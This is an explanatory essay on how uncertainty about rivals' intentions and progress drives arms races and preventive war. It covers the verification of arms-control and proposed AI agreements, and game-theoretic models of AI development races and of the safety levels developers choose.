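# Uncertainty About Rivals' Intentions and Capabilities, and the Verification of Agreements on Catastrophic Risks

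## What rivals do not know about each other, and what verification means

States and companies that compete over dangerous technologies know far more about their own plans, weapons and research than about their rivals'. This ignorance can lead to arms races, to attacks on rivals before they grow stronger, and to developers neglecting safety for fear of falling behind. Verification, which means judging whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, is the main remedy states have tried. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles in 1972 and relied on satellites to check each other's compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants for signs that material is going into bombs. Researchers now propose comparable checks on artificial intelligence (AI) development. The two recurring questions are how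 ignorance of a rival becomes dangerous and how much states can check without giving up more secrecy than they are willing to.

### Intentions, capabilities and progress

*Intention* is what an actor plans or would choose to do, now or once it is stronger. A government whose neighbour deploys missiles wants to know whether the neighbour would ever fire them first. *Capability* is what an actor can do now. The question might be whether a vaccine plant has the equipment and staff to produce a biological weapon in quantity. *Progress* is how close an actor is to a capability it does not yet have, and how fast it is getting there. An AI company may know roughly what a competitor's released model can do but not know whether the competitor is three months or two years from a much stronger one.

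All of these can be *private information*, something one side knows about itself that the other side cannot observe, though some are easier to keep private than others. Missiles and factories are harder to hide because they take up space. Progress is partly visible in buildings and purchases, but some of it consists of results that nobody publishes. A plan to attack may exist only in the heads of a few people. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato writes in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that even in open democracies, a handful of officials hold such plans closely and can lie about them if pressed. Plans also change as leaders come and go and the balance of power shifts, so even a government that knew its rival's intentions today would not know what the rival will want in ten years.

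Asking rivals does not help much, because they have reasons to mislead in both directions. A state that plans an attack gains by looking peaceful, while a peaceful state may gain by looking dangerous, since that deters attackers. A government may hide a weapon so that nobody builds a defence against it, or hint at weapons it lacks, as Iraq's did before 2003 to deter Iran. The leader in a technological race may keep quiet so that rivals do not speed up or copy its methods, while a laggard may boast to keep allies and investors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, adds that if a large lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, early warning would help the side that was behind and weaken the leader, who would then have little reason to accept monitoring. Statements that require no sacrifice therefore carry little weight because, as the political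 scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sets out the reasoning, an actor with bad intentions could make them as easily as one with good intentions.

One way round this is to look at what a rival builds. Yarhi-Milo describes a school of thought that treats big changes in armament, such as a one-sided reduction, as credible evidence of intention. They may sometimes be, but a state can see a rival's capability without knowing its purpose. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because one in the interior could help to guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials agreed that the radar existed but said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union eventually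 admitted the violation, but the most alarming reading of it was wrong. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that the site was a matter of convenience and that the radar was unfit to guide interceptors.

*Dual use*, where a thing has both permitted and forbidden uses, makes the inference harder still. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large cluster of AI chips may likewise serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. The most demanding job for such a cluster is a frontier *training run*, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. Software passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers a little at a time. A run that kept 10,000 chips busy for three months would take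 a single chip 2,500 years, so developers link thousands of chips and run them side by side for months.

Rosato argues that because intentions are hard to read, intense competition between the United States and China is all but inevitable if China keeps rising. His argument set off a debate, with replies from Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Rosato makes a good case that governments cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but evidence can still make them much more or less worried.

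### Monitoring, verification and transparency

*Monitoring* is collecting information about an actor's activities. *Verification* is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether an actor complies with an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses "verification" for both the gathering and the judging, while the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) keeps them separate. Satellites and inspectors supply data, analysts use the data to assess the other side's forces, and political leaders decide whether there has been a violation. That decision usually requires judgment, because treaty wording can be vague and the data ambiguous. A state that spies on a rival with which it has no agreement is monitoring but not verifying.

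*Transparency* is how visible an actor's activities are to others, whether or not an agreement exists. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) treats it as a spectrum, from voluntary announcements to exchanges of data under a treaty. In 2010, for example, the United States voluntarily announced that it had held 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009. A government can also stop making voluntary disclosures like this one.

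When many states join a treaty on equal terms, inspectors check capability. UNIDIR explains that treating every party alike means asking what a state could do with its equipment, whatever it wants to do. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state might acquire bomb material, it does not judge whether the state intends to take any of them. This is expensive because most of the effort goes to countries that would never cheat, but it means inspectors don't have to determine a state's intentions, which they have no good way of doing.

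### What each means of monitoring can observe

*Unilateral monitoring* needs no help from the monitored side. States do most of it with satellites, radar stations and listening posts, which are good at finding large, fixed, outdoor objects, such as missile silos or the power lines and cooling plant of a data centre. These tools can also pick up the data on a missile's characteristics that it transmits during a test flight, but they cannot show what is happening inside buildings. Espionage, whether through agents, intercepted messages or computer intrusion, can do that, and it is the only one of these methods with much chance of revealing a rival's actual plans. However, a government can seldom show others its evidence from espionage without revealing how it was obtained.

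*Cooperative monitoring* happens with the monitored side's permission. It usually begins with declarations, in which each party lists the number, type and location of the items that an agreement limits. Declarations give the other parties something to check, though they prove nothing by themselves. A banned item found at an unlisted location is hard to explain away.

Inspectors can go indoors, count, weigh and take samples. Under the START treaty of 1991, American and Soviet inspectors could choose a deployed missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, and the particles they collect can reveal both past and present work with nuclear material. UNIDIR describes arrangements that give the host some protection by letting it drape equipment, switch off certain computers or keep inspectors to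 designated areas.

Cameras, radiation detectors and seals (devices that show whether someone has opened a container) monitor sites between inspectors' visits. Nuclear facilities hold more than 23,000 such seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty. The treaty would also put meters for power, heat and network traffic in AI data centres. These readings can show that chips are working hard, but they are weaker evidence of what the chips are computing, and they cover only sites that have meters.

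People may be the best source of information about secret sites. An engineer who works at one knows that it exists and may know what it is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six ways of checking an AI agreement, and describes them as simpler and closer to ready than methods that rely on new hardware. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are.

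### Missed violations, false alarms and breakout time

*Detection probability* is the chance that monitoring reveals a violation, given that one is under way. Part of it comes down to how much inspectors look at. The IAEA estimates the number of items to check, n, with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in store, D is the smallest number that a cheat must tamper with to get the amount it wants, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The IAEA takes 8 kg as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, so a cheat must empty at least four containers. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must measure 44 containers; for 50%, 16 are enough, and for 20%, six. The agency commonly works with these three levels. The true detection probability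 is lower if the instruments sometimes fail to notice that a container is short.

A *false alarm* is apparent evidence of a violation that did not happen. In the early 1960s, for example, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, while Moscow offered three. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. With a given instrument, a monitor who sounds the alarm on weaker evidence will catch more violators but also accuse more honest parties. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability at a small value, such as 1%, in its statistical tests on nuclear accounts.

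*Breakout time* is how long a violator needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it starts. Detection is most useful if it leaves the other parties enough of that time to respond, so American officials have asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation of a treaty soon enough to offset it. The IAEA uses a related measure, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities. An inspector who visits every three months has a fair chance of catching the slowest of these conversions in progress, but could easily learn of the fastest one weeks after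 it was over.

If a training run lasts for months, monitors have months to notice it. Once it ends, the model is a set of files that its owner can copy. Daley writes that a system that catches a forbidden run only at that point provides information but no warning. Such late detection can't stop the violation, but UNIDIR points out that it can still help the other parties mount a response.

### How much an alarm should change a belief

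Even a prompt alarm does not prove cheating. Suppose that 1,000 parties sign an agreement and 10% of them cheat. Monitoring catches 90% of the cheaters and raises a false alarm for 5% of the honest parties. Of the 100 cheaters, 90 set off an alarm and 10 do not. Of the 900 honest parties, 45 set off an alarm and 855 do not. Of the 135 alarms, two-thirds are genuine. Of the 865 parties with no alarm, 10 are cheating, or about 1%.

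Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. The starting odds of cheating are 1 to 9. After an alarm, multiply them by the detection probability divided by the false alarm rate (90/5, or 18), which gives 2 to 1. After silence, multiply by the chance of missing a cheat divided by the chance of rightly clearing an honest party (10/95). With the same monitoring and different starting beliefs, the results are:

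| Belief in cheating beforehand | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not will treat an alarm as near proof of cheating. If there is no alarm, its estimate of the chance of cheating falls only to about 10%, which was the less suspicious government's estimate before any monitoring.

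Better monitoring helps, but missed cheating and false alarms have different effects. A government might think there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and have monitoring that would detect cheating 20% of the time and raise a false alarm against an honest rival 1% of the time. An alarm would then raise the probability of cheating to about 69%, because honest parties so rarely cause one. The absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 8%. A government can take reassurance from silence only if its monitoring would probably have caught a cheat.

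The arithmetic also assumes that everyone knows the error rates and that cheaters do not learn to evade the monitoring. Between two rival powers, the starting figure is a guess about one adversary's intentions, not a count across a thousand parties. Two governments that start from different guesses can see the same alarm, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the rival is cheating.

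## Models of how uncertainty leads to arms races and war

Political scientists and economists use simple mathematical models to study rivals who know too little about each other. In a model, each side has a few choices, and every outcome is given a number. Researchers then work out what a side would do to get the best result for itself. Because the numbers are invented, the models can't be used to estimate how often uncertainty causes wars. They can help identify which kinds of uncertainty could push sensible, peaceful governments into arming or fighting, and whether learning more would stop them.

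### Why peaceful states arm against each other

The *security dilemma* is the problem that steps one state takes to make itself safer can make another less safe. For example, a country might buy missiles because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour sees the missiles but can't tell that they were bought out of fear, so it buys missiles too. The best-known account is Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), Jervis traced the danger to uncertainty about the other side's intentions and to the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities.

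The political scientist Andrew Kydd later turned this into a model of trust. Two states each decide whether to arm or hold back. A peaceful state might value the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race in which both sides arm at 2, and being the only one unarmed at 0. Its rival may have the same preferences, but some states are aggressive and arm whatever their rival does. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident that its rival will hold back will therefore arm, even though it wants no race and its rival probably doesn't either.

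A state may have reason to arm even if it knows its rival is peaceful, because a peaceful rival will also arm if it distrusts that state. Promises not to arm don't remove this distrust, since even a state that has decided to arm does better if its rival doesn't (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has reason to make the same promise.

Monitoring can help even if it reveals nothing about a rival's intentions. Suppose satellites would show a rival's build-up early enough for the state to respond, which raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5. Holding back is now worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the state needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will hold back, down from two-thirds. The state trusts its rival no more than before, but it loses less if the rival arms.

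Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has this structure. Racing risks war and loss of control of the AI, so informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. The argument depends on governments seeing the risks that way. A government that thought it could win safely might value arming alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then do better by arming whatever its rival did, even if it trusted the rival to hold back. Monitoring would still help if it let the rival respond in time to make arming alone worth less than 4.

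Kydd concluded that conflicts between two peaceful states are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. The example above suggests the same. If two-thirds of states are peaceful and everyone knows it, the chance that two rivals picked at random are both peaceful is 4/9, or 44%. This is the largest share of arms races that could be needless in this sense, because if peaceful states were any more common, they would trust each other enough to hold back. With early warning, the same calculation gives 1/9, or 11%.

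Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that real rivals face each other year after year and sometimes misread what they see. Suppose a state holds back, but its rival mistakes a training exercise for a threat and arms. The first state, unaware of the mistake, sees its rival arming for no apparent reason and takes this as evidence of hostility. In their repeated model, such misreadings can lead to lasting conflict between peaceful states, and the probability of such conflict can stay substantial even as misreadings become very rare. If each side knows what the other has seen, cooperation eventually returns, which is a good reason to give both sides the same monitoring data.

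### Why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because fighting destroys lives and resources, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. It gives two main reasons they may fail to reach one: private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, and commitment problems.

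A variant of Fearon's example illustrates how private information can lead to war. Two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. One state knows that it would win with 80% probability, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and will accept nothing less. Its rival thinks each side has a 50% chance of winning, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war and will concede at most 60. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If the rival knew the true odds, it would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from war and would concede up to 90. Both states would then accept any deal that gave the stronger one between 70 and 90.

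A side that turns down 60 may be strong, or it may be bluffing. Suppose its rival thinks it is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 20% chance. The rival can make one final offer. An offer of 70 would satisfy either kind of opponent and leave the rival with 30. An offer of 10 would satisfy only a weak opponent, leaving the rival with 90. A strong opponent would fight, leaving the rival with 10. Offering 10 therefore gives the rival an average of 50, which is more than 30, so it offers 10 and accepts an even chance of war. A strong side can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak side would say the same thing to get 70 instead of 10.

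Fearon finds this pattern in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

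In July 1914, the uncertainty was about Russia's willingness to fight. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warnings if it were bluffing.

AI could make disagreements about strength more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers, so both sides could expect to win.

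The same bargaining motives can keep rivals from even discussing arms control. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that a government that looks eager for an agreement invites the other side to demand concessions in return, for instance over Ukraine. As a result, two governments may each pretend not to care about limits that both want.

### How costly signals work

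False statements are easy to make, so states can try to show what they know or want through *costly signals*, which are actions that a state with different information or intentions would be less willing to take. Mobilising an army, for example, costs money and makes backing down embarrassing, so a government that did not intend to fight would hesitate to do it. Such signals are convincing largely because they are dangerous, and Fearon warns that they can themselves raise the risk of war.

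A state can also use signals to reassure a rival, for example by scrapping some of its missiles without waiting for the rival to do the same. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The rival can then treat the cut as evidence of trustworthiness, because an aggressive state would probably not have made it. If an aggressive state has as much to gain from being trusted as a trustworthy one, it will make the same cut, and the rival will learn nothing from it.

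### When a promise of restraint will not hold

Fearon's other explanation is the *commitment problem*, which can cause war even without uncertainty. It arises when both sides want a promise kept, but one of them would later gain by breaking it. The main example is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its rival to become stronger.

Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war reduces each state's payoff by 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining state and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising one. Both would prefer a deal that gives the declining state all of this year's prize and 60 of next year's, for a total of 160, and gives the rising state the remaining 40.

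Next year, however, the rising state could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for the 40 it had promised to accept. The declining state can count on at most 30 next year, or 130 in all, which is less than the 150 it expects from fighting now. So it attacks, although both sides know all the facts and neither has lied. Peace is possible in this example only if the declining state's chance of winning next year is at least 40%.

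Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one round to the next, by more than the amount that peace would save. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, this happens when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's probability of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. That is much less than in the two-year example, because the prize now recurs indefinitely and handing over one year's share makes little difference.

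Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars that start because striking first is an advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a shift in power. With a tenth of the prize at stake, no deal is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's odds of winning by about 11 points. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other problems worse by leaving less room for a deal.

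### Preventive war over suspected programmes

Powell's model takes the change in power as given. This fits some changes, such as economic growth, which a country can hardly be asked to stop. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons, so the risk of war depends on how well rivals can observe that investment. If they can see it perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build weapons in secret and reveal them when it is too late to respond. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

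How much evidence a government needs before it attacks depends on how much it would lose from a war and how much it would lose if its rival got nuclear weapons. Suppose it would lose 30 from a preventive war and 100 if the rival got the weapons. It gains by attacking once it believes that the chance of a successful programme is above 30%. If its estimates are accurate, up to 70% of attacks made at that level of suspicion would hit a state with no such programme. If it would lose only 10 from the war, it would attack at 10%, and up to 90% of those attacks would be mistakes. Attacks are therefore more likely to be mistakes when the attacker expects to lose less from the war.

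A government that initially thinks a secret programme is as likely as not may attack even after its monitoring finds nothing. If the monitoring would detect a programme only 20% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate, finding nothing lowers the government's estimate to about 45%, which is still above the 30% level at which it attacks. With the 90% detection probability and 5% false alarm rate used earlier, finding nothing would lower the estimate to 9.5%, and the government would not attack. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, shows how much harm can result when a search that finds nothing fails to reassure. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure may also expose the monitored state to attack, a problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled.

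Even a government that is sure a rival has a nuclear programme has to decide when to act. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees a rival's progress towards a weapon imperfectly. Without a deal, the state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It waits because the programme may stall or end without a war. But it can't wait too long, because once the rival has the weapon, the state makes concessions instead of fighting.

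Suppose the losses are the same as before and the programme has a 20% chance of collapsing during the coming year. Attacking now brings a loss of 30. Waiting brings a loss of 100 if the rival finishes within the year, none if the programme collapses, and 30 from an attack next year if neither happens. If the rival has a 5% chance of finishing within the year, the average loss from waiting is 27.5, so the observer waits. If that chance is 20%, the average loss from waiting is 38, so the observer attacks. The two options are equally good when the chance is just under 9%.

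The observer's decision whether to attack therefore depends on how far it thinks the weapons programme has progressed. It may start an unnecessary war if it overestimates that progress, or be surprised by a finished weapon if it underestimates it. Both outcomes occur in the model even though the observer makes the best use of what it knows.

Estimated time to completion also affects diplomacy. In a 2018 paper, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or nearly finished, and unlikely in between. Breaking an early deal brings sanctions, while breaking a late one brings immediate conflict. A late deal also has to offer the state more, so a state that expects to get one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

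Better intelligence does not always discourage proliferation, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 paper. A measure that deters one state may encourage another. One possible reason is that an observer confident of timely warning may be willing to let a programme run longer.

### Whether a country ahead in AI could show restraint

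Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to a scenario in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning it could get its way against any rival and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage will be possible. But rivals who feared for their survival might attack to prevent it, so Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince them that it would not use its new power to threaten their existence.

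They describe two main obstacles. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a signal sent today may mean little once the sender is far more powerful. A promise that would be embarrassing to break now might have few consequences if broken later, when other countries could no longer retaliate. Spending money to show good faith fails for the reason Kydd's condition suggests. An aggressive government would gain at least as much as a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it could then wait until it was dominant and exploit that position, so it would willingly spend the same amount.

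The *type shift problem* is the familiar one that intentions change when leaders do. ("Type" is the game theorists' word for a player's hidden characteristics.) Great power might also change the leaders who sent the signal. In the formal version, the rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is the rival's cost of a preventive war and V is what it would lose if the United States turned on it. With a cost of 30 and a loss of 100, the rival will tolerate at most a 30% chance.

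Patell and Guest prefer measures that would change what the United States could gain or do. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its commitments. A government with overwhelming power might consider losing the chips minor, or take them back by force. The United States could also build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help attack other states. A rival would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. Patell and Guest consider both checks very difficult. They suggest combining several weaker measures, such as more congressional control over first strikes.

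They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will gain it. Even if the rival were certain of American aggression, it would see only a 25% chance of being destroyed, below the 30% at which it would attack. A modest signal of restraint would lower that estimate further. And if the rival expects to catch up eventually, it needs reassurance only until then.

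This argument seems right, but the reassurance is fragile. If the rival learned that the advantage was certain to arrive, it would have to believe the chance of aggression was at most 30% to stay reassured. News of a technical breakthrough could therefore undo the reassurance even if American intentions did not change.

*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can respond to a rising one with limited containment, short of war. Containment leaves a dishonest rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes a more believable signal. In the model, such signals can avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. It is less clear that containment would work against a rival whose advantage was about to become permanent.

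### What better information can and cannot solve

Better information is most effective at preventing wars caused by mistaken beliefs. A state might learn that its rival is stronger than it thought, that a suspected weapons programme does not exist, or that a weapon is years from completion. Better information can also give peaceful states enough warning to risk holding back. In each case, someone has to be able to reveal the facts credibly without losing the advantage those facts describe, which Japan could not do in 1904.

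Reducing uncertainty can't remove a real conflict of aims. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s. The government was uncertain how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became convinced that he wanted more than it would ever give, and grew more willing to fight. Leaders can also feel certain without being well informed. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders who overrate the precision of their information can become more likely to go to war.

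Knowing a state's present intentions also doesn't bind its future governments. Limiting those governments' capabilities may help, but other states will accept such limits only if monitoring can reveal a violation in time for them to respond. Violations are easiest to detect when the dangerous capability requires a large, visible investment. If a state can gain that capability through ordinary economic growth, or through research that other states can't see, there may be no violation to detect until power has already shifted.

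## Models of whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

In the bargaining models, the danger was war, and better information usually reduced it. A race to build a powerful technology carries another danger: a hurried developer may cause an accident that harms everyone. Information can make such an accident more likely, because a developer that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. Researchers have built several models of these races since 2013. They agree that information can increase the risk of an accident but disagree about how often this harm outweighs the benefit.

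### If the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, called its capability, c, is drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

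A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which will seldom be enough for a weak team to win if μ is 10 but often will be if μ is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. If there are two teams, with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, that level of enmity means a team gains nothing from its rival's success, so each team maximises its own chance of winning safely.

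With no information, each team has a 50% chance of winning if both take full precautions. A team that cut its safety to 0.8 would win about 60% of the time, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to about 48%. Neither team therefore has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is 0.

With private information, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it would rarely win by being careful. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.5, wins half the time and wins safely a quarter of the time. At a safety level of 0.8, it would win only 20% of the time and win safely 16% of the time. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 1/3.

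With public information, the outcome depends on the gap between the teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and takes full precautions. The follower would then lower its own safety to just under 0.7 to overtake, since it gets nothing if the leader wins. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions and so no longer gains from overtaking. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. But the gap is below 1 in three-quarters of such pairs, and the risk in those cases averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

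Public information is therefore the most dangerous condition in this example. Under private information, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which means that both teams must be weak, but under public information it can happen whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

At lower enmity the order can change. These are the model's results for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
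|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, public information is safer than private. A team that half-values its rival's success stops trying to catch up sooner, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. When the same teams know only their own capabilities, even the strongest possible team accepts a one-third risk, because it can't tell whether a rival is just behind. In the third row, capabilities are more spread out, so two weak teams rarely meet, and private information is safer again.

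The number of teams can affect the risk more than information does. With five teams instead of two in the first row, the risk is 60% with no information and about 67% in the other two conditions.

In the model, the race is always safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of capabilities an *information hazard*, meaning true information that causes harm when people have it. In 2013 they thought real developers were close to this ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is less convincing for companies that already sell powerful models, and no policy could make a company forget what it knows about itself. Governments and companies therefore mostly have to choose between keeping each company's capabilities private and making them public.

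### If luck plays a part

The 2013 model makes level rivals reckless because the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of its structure, with two states as the players, but let the weaker performer win sometimes. The chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure luck. A lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time at m = 2 and 99% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

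If two fully hostile states know they are level and one lowers its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. A win at safety level s is worth s on average, so the state gains s × mx/4. It also loses x/2, because the risk of disaster rises by x in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/m. At m = 10, both states settle on a safety level of 0.2, with an 80% risk of disaster. At m = 2, both take full precautions, although they are just as hostile and just as close.

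Adding luck to the race soon makes evenly matched rivals more cautious, which removes most of the danger of public information. Luck has less effect under private information, where much of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and gamble in case their rival is weak too. Public information also lets rivals discover when they are far apart, and they then compete less. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time, so a lead has to be quite decisive before public information becomes the more dangerous of the two. This threshold would change with other values of enmity and μ.

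Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret programme, though fear of a German bomb would also have pushed it to do this. To illustrate the effect of learning that a rival is close, they cite the launch of Sputnik in 1957, after which President Eisenhower gave a delayed American satellite project higher priority. These examples show states speeding up, but they are weaker evidence that states gave up safety, since a state can publish less or spend more on a satellite without skipping precautions.

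In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also point out that leading AI companies regularly published results on capabilities while investing heavily in safety. This is not what one would expect from the 2013 model. However, the companies may have had other reasons to invest in safety, such as reassuring customers and regulators.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each side's caution slows only itself but makes both sides safer. With no information, full enmity and equal contributions to the risk, this can halve the safety level that both sides choose. In their simulations, the risk also rises under private and public information. A disclosure policy aimed only at the two front-runners could therefore miss part of the danger.

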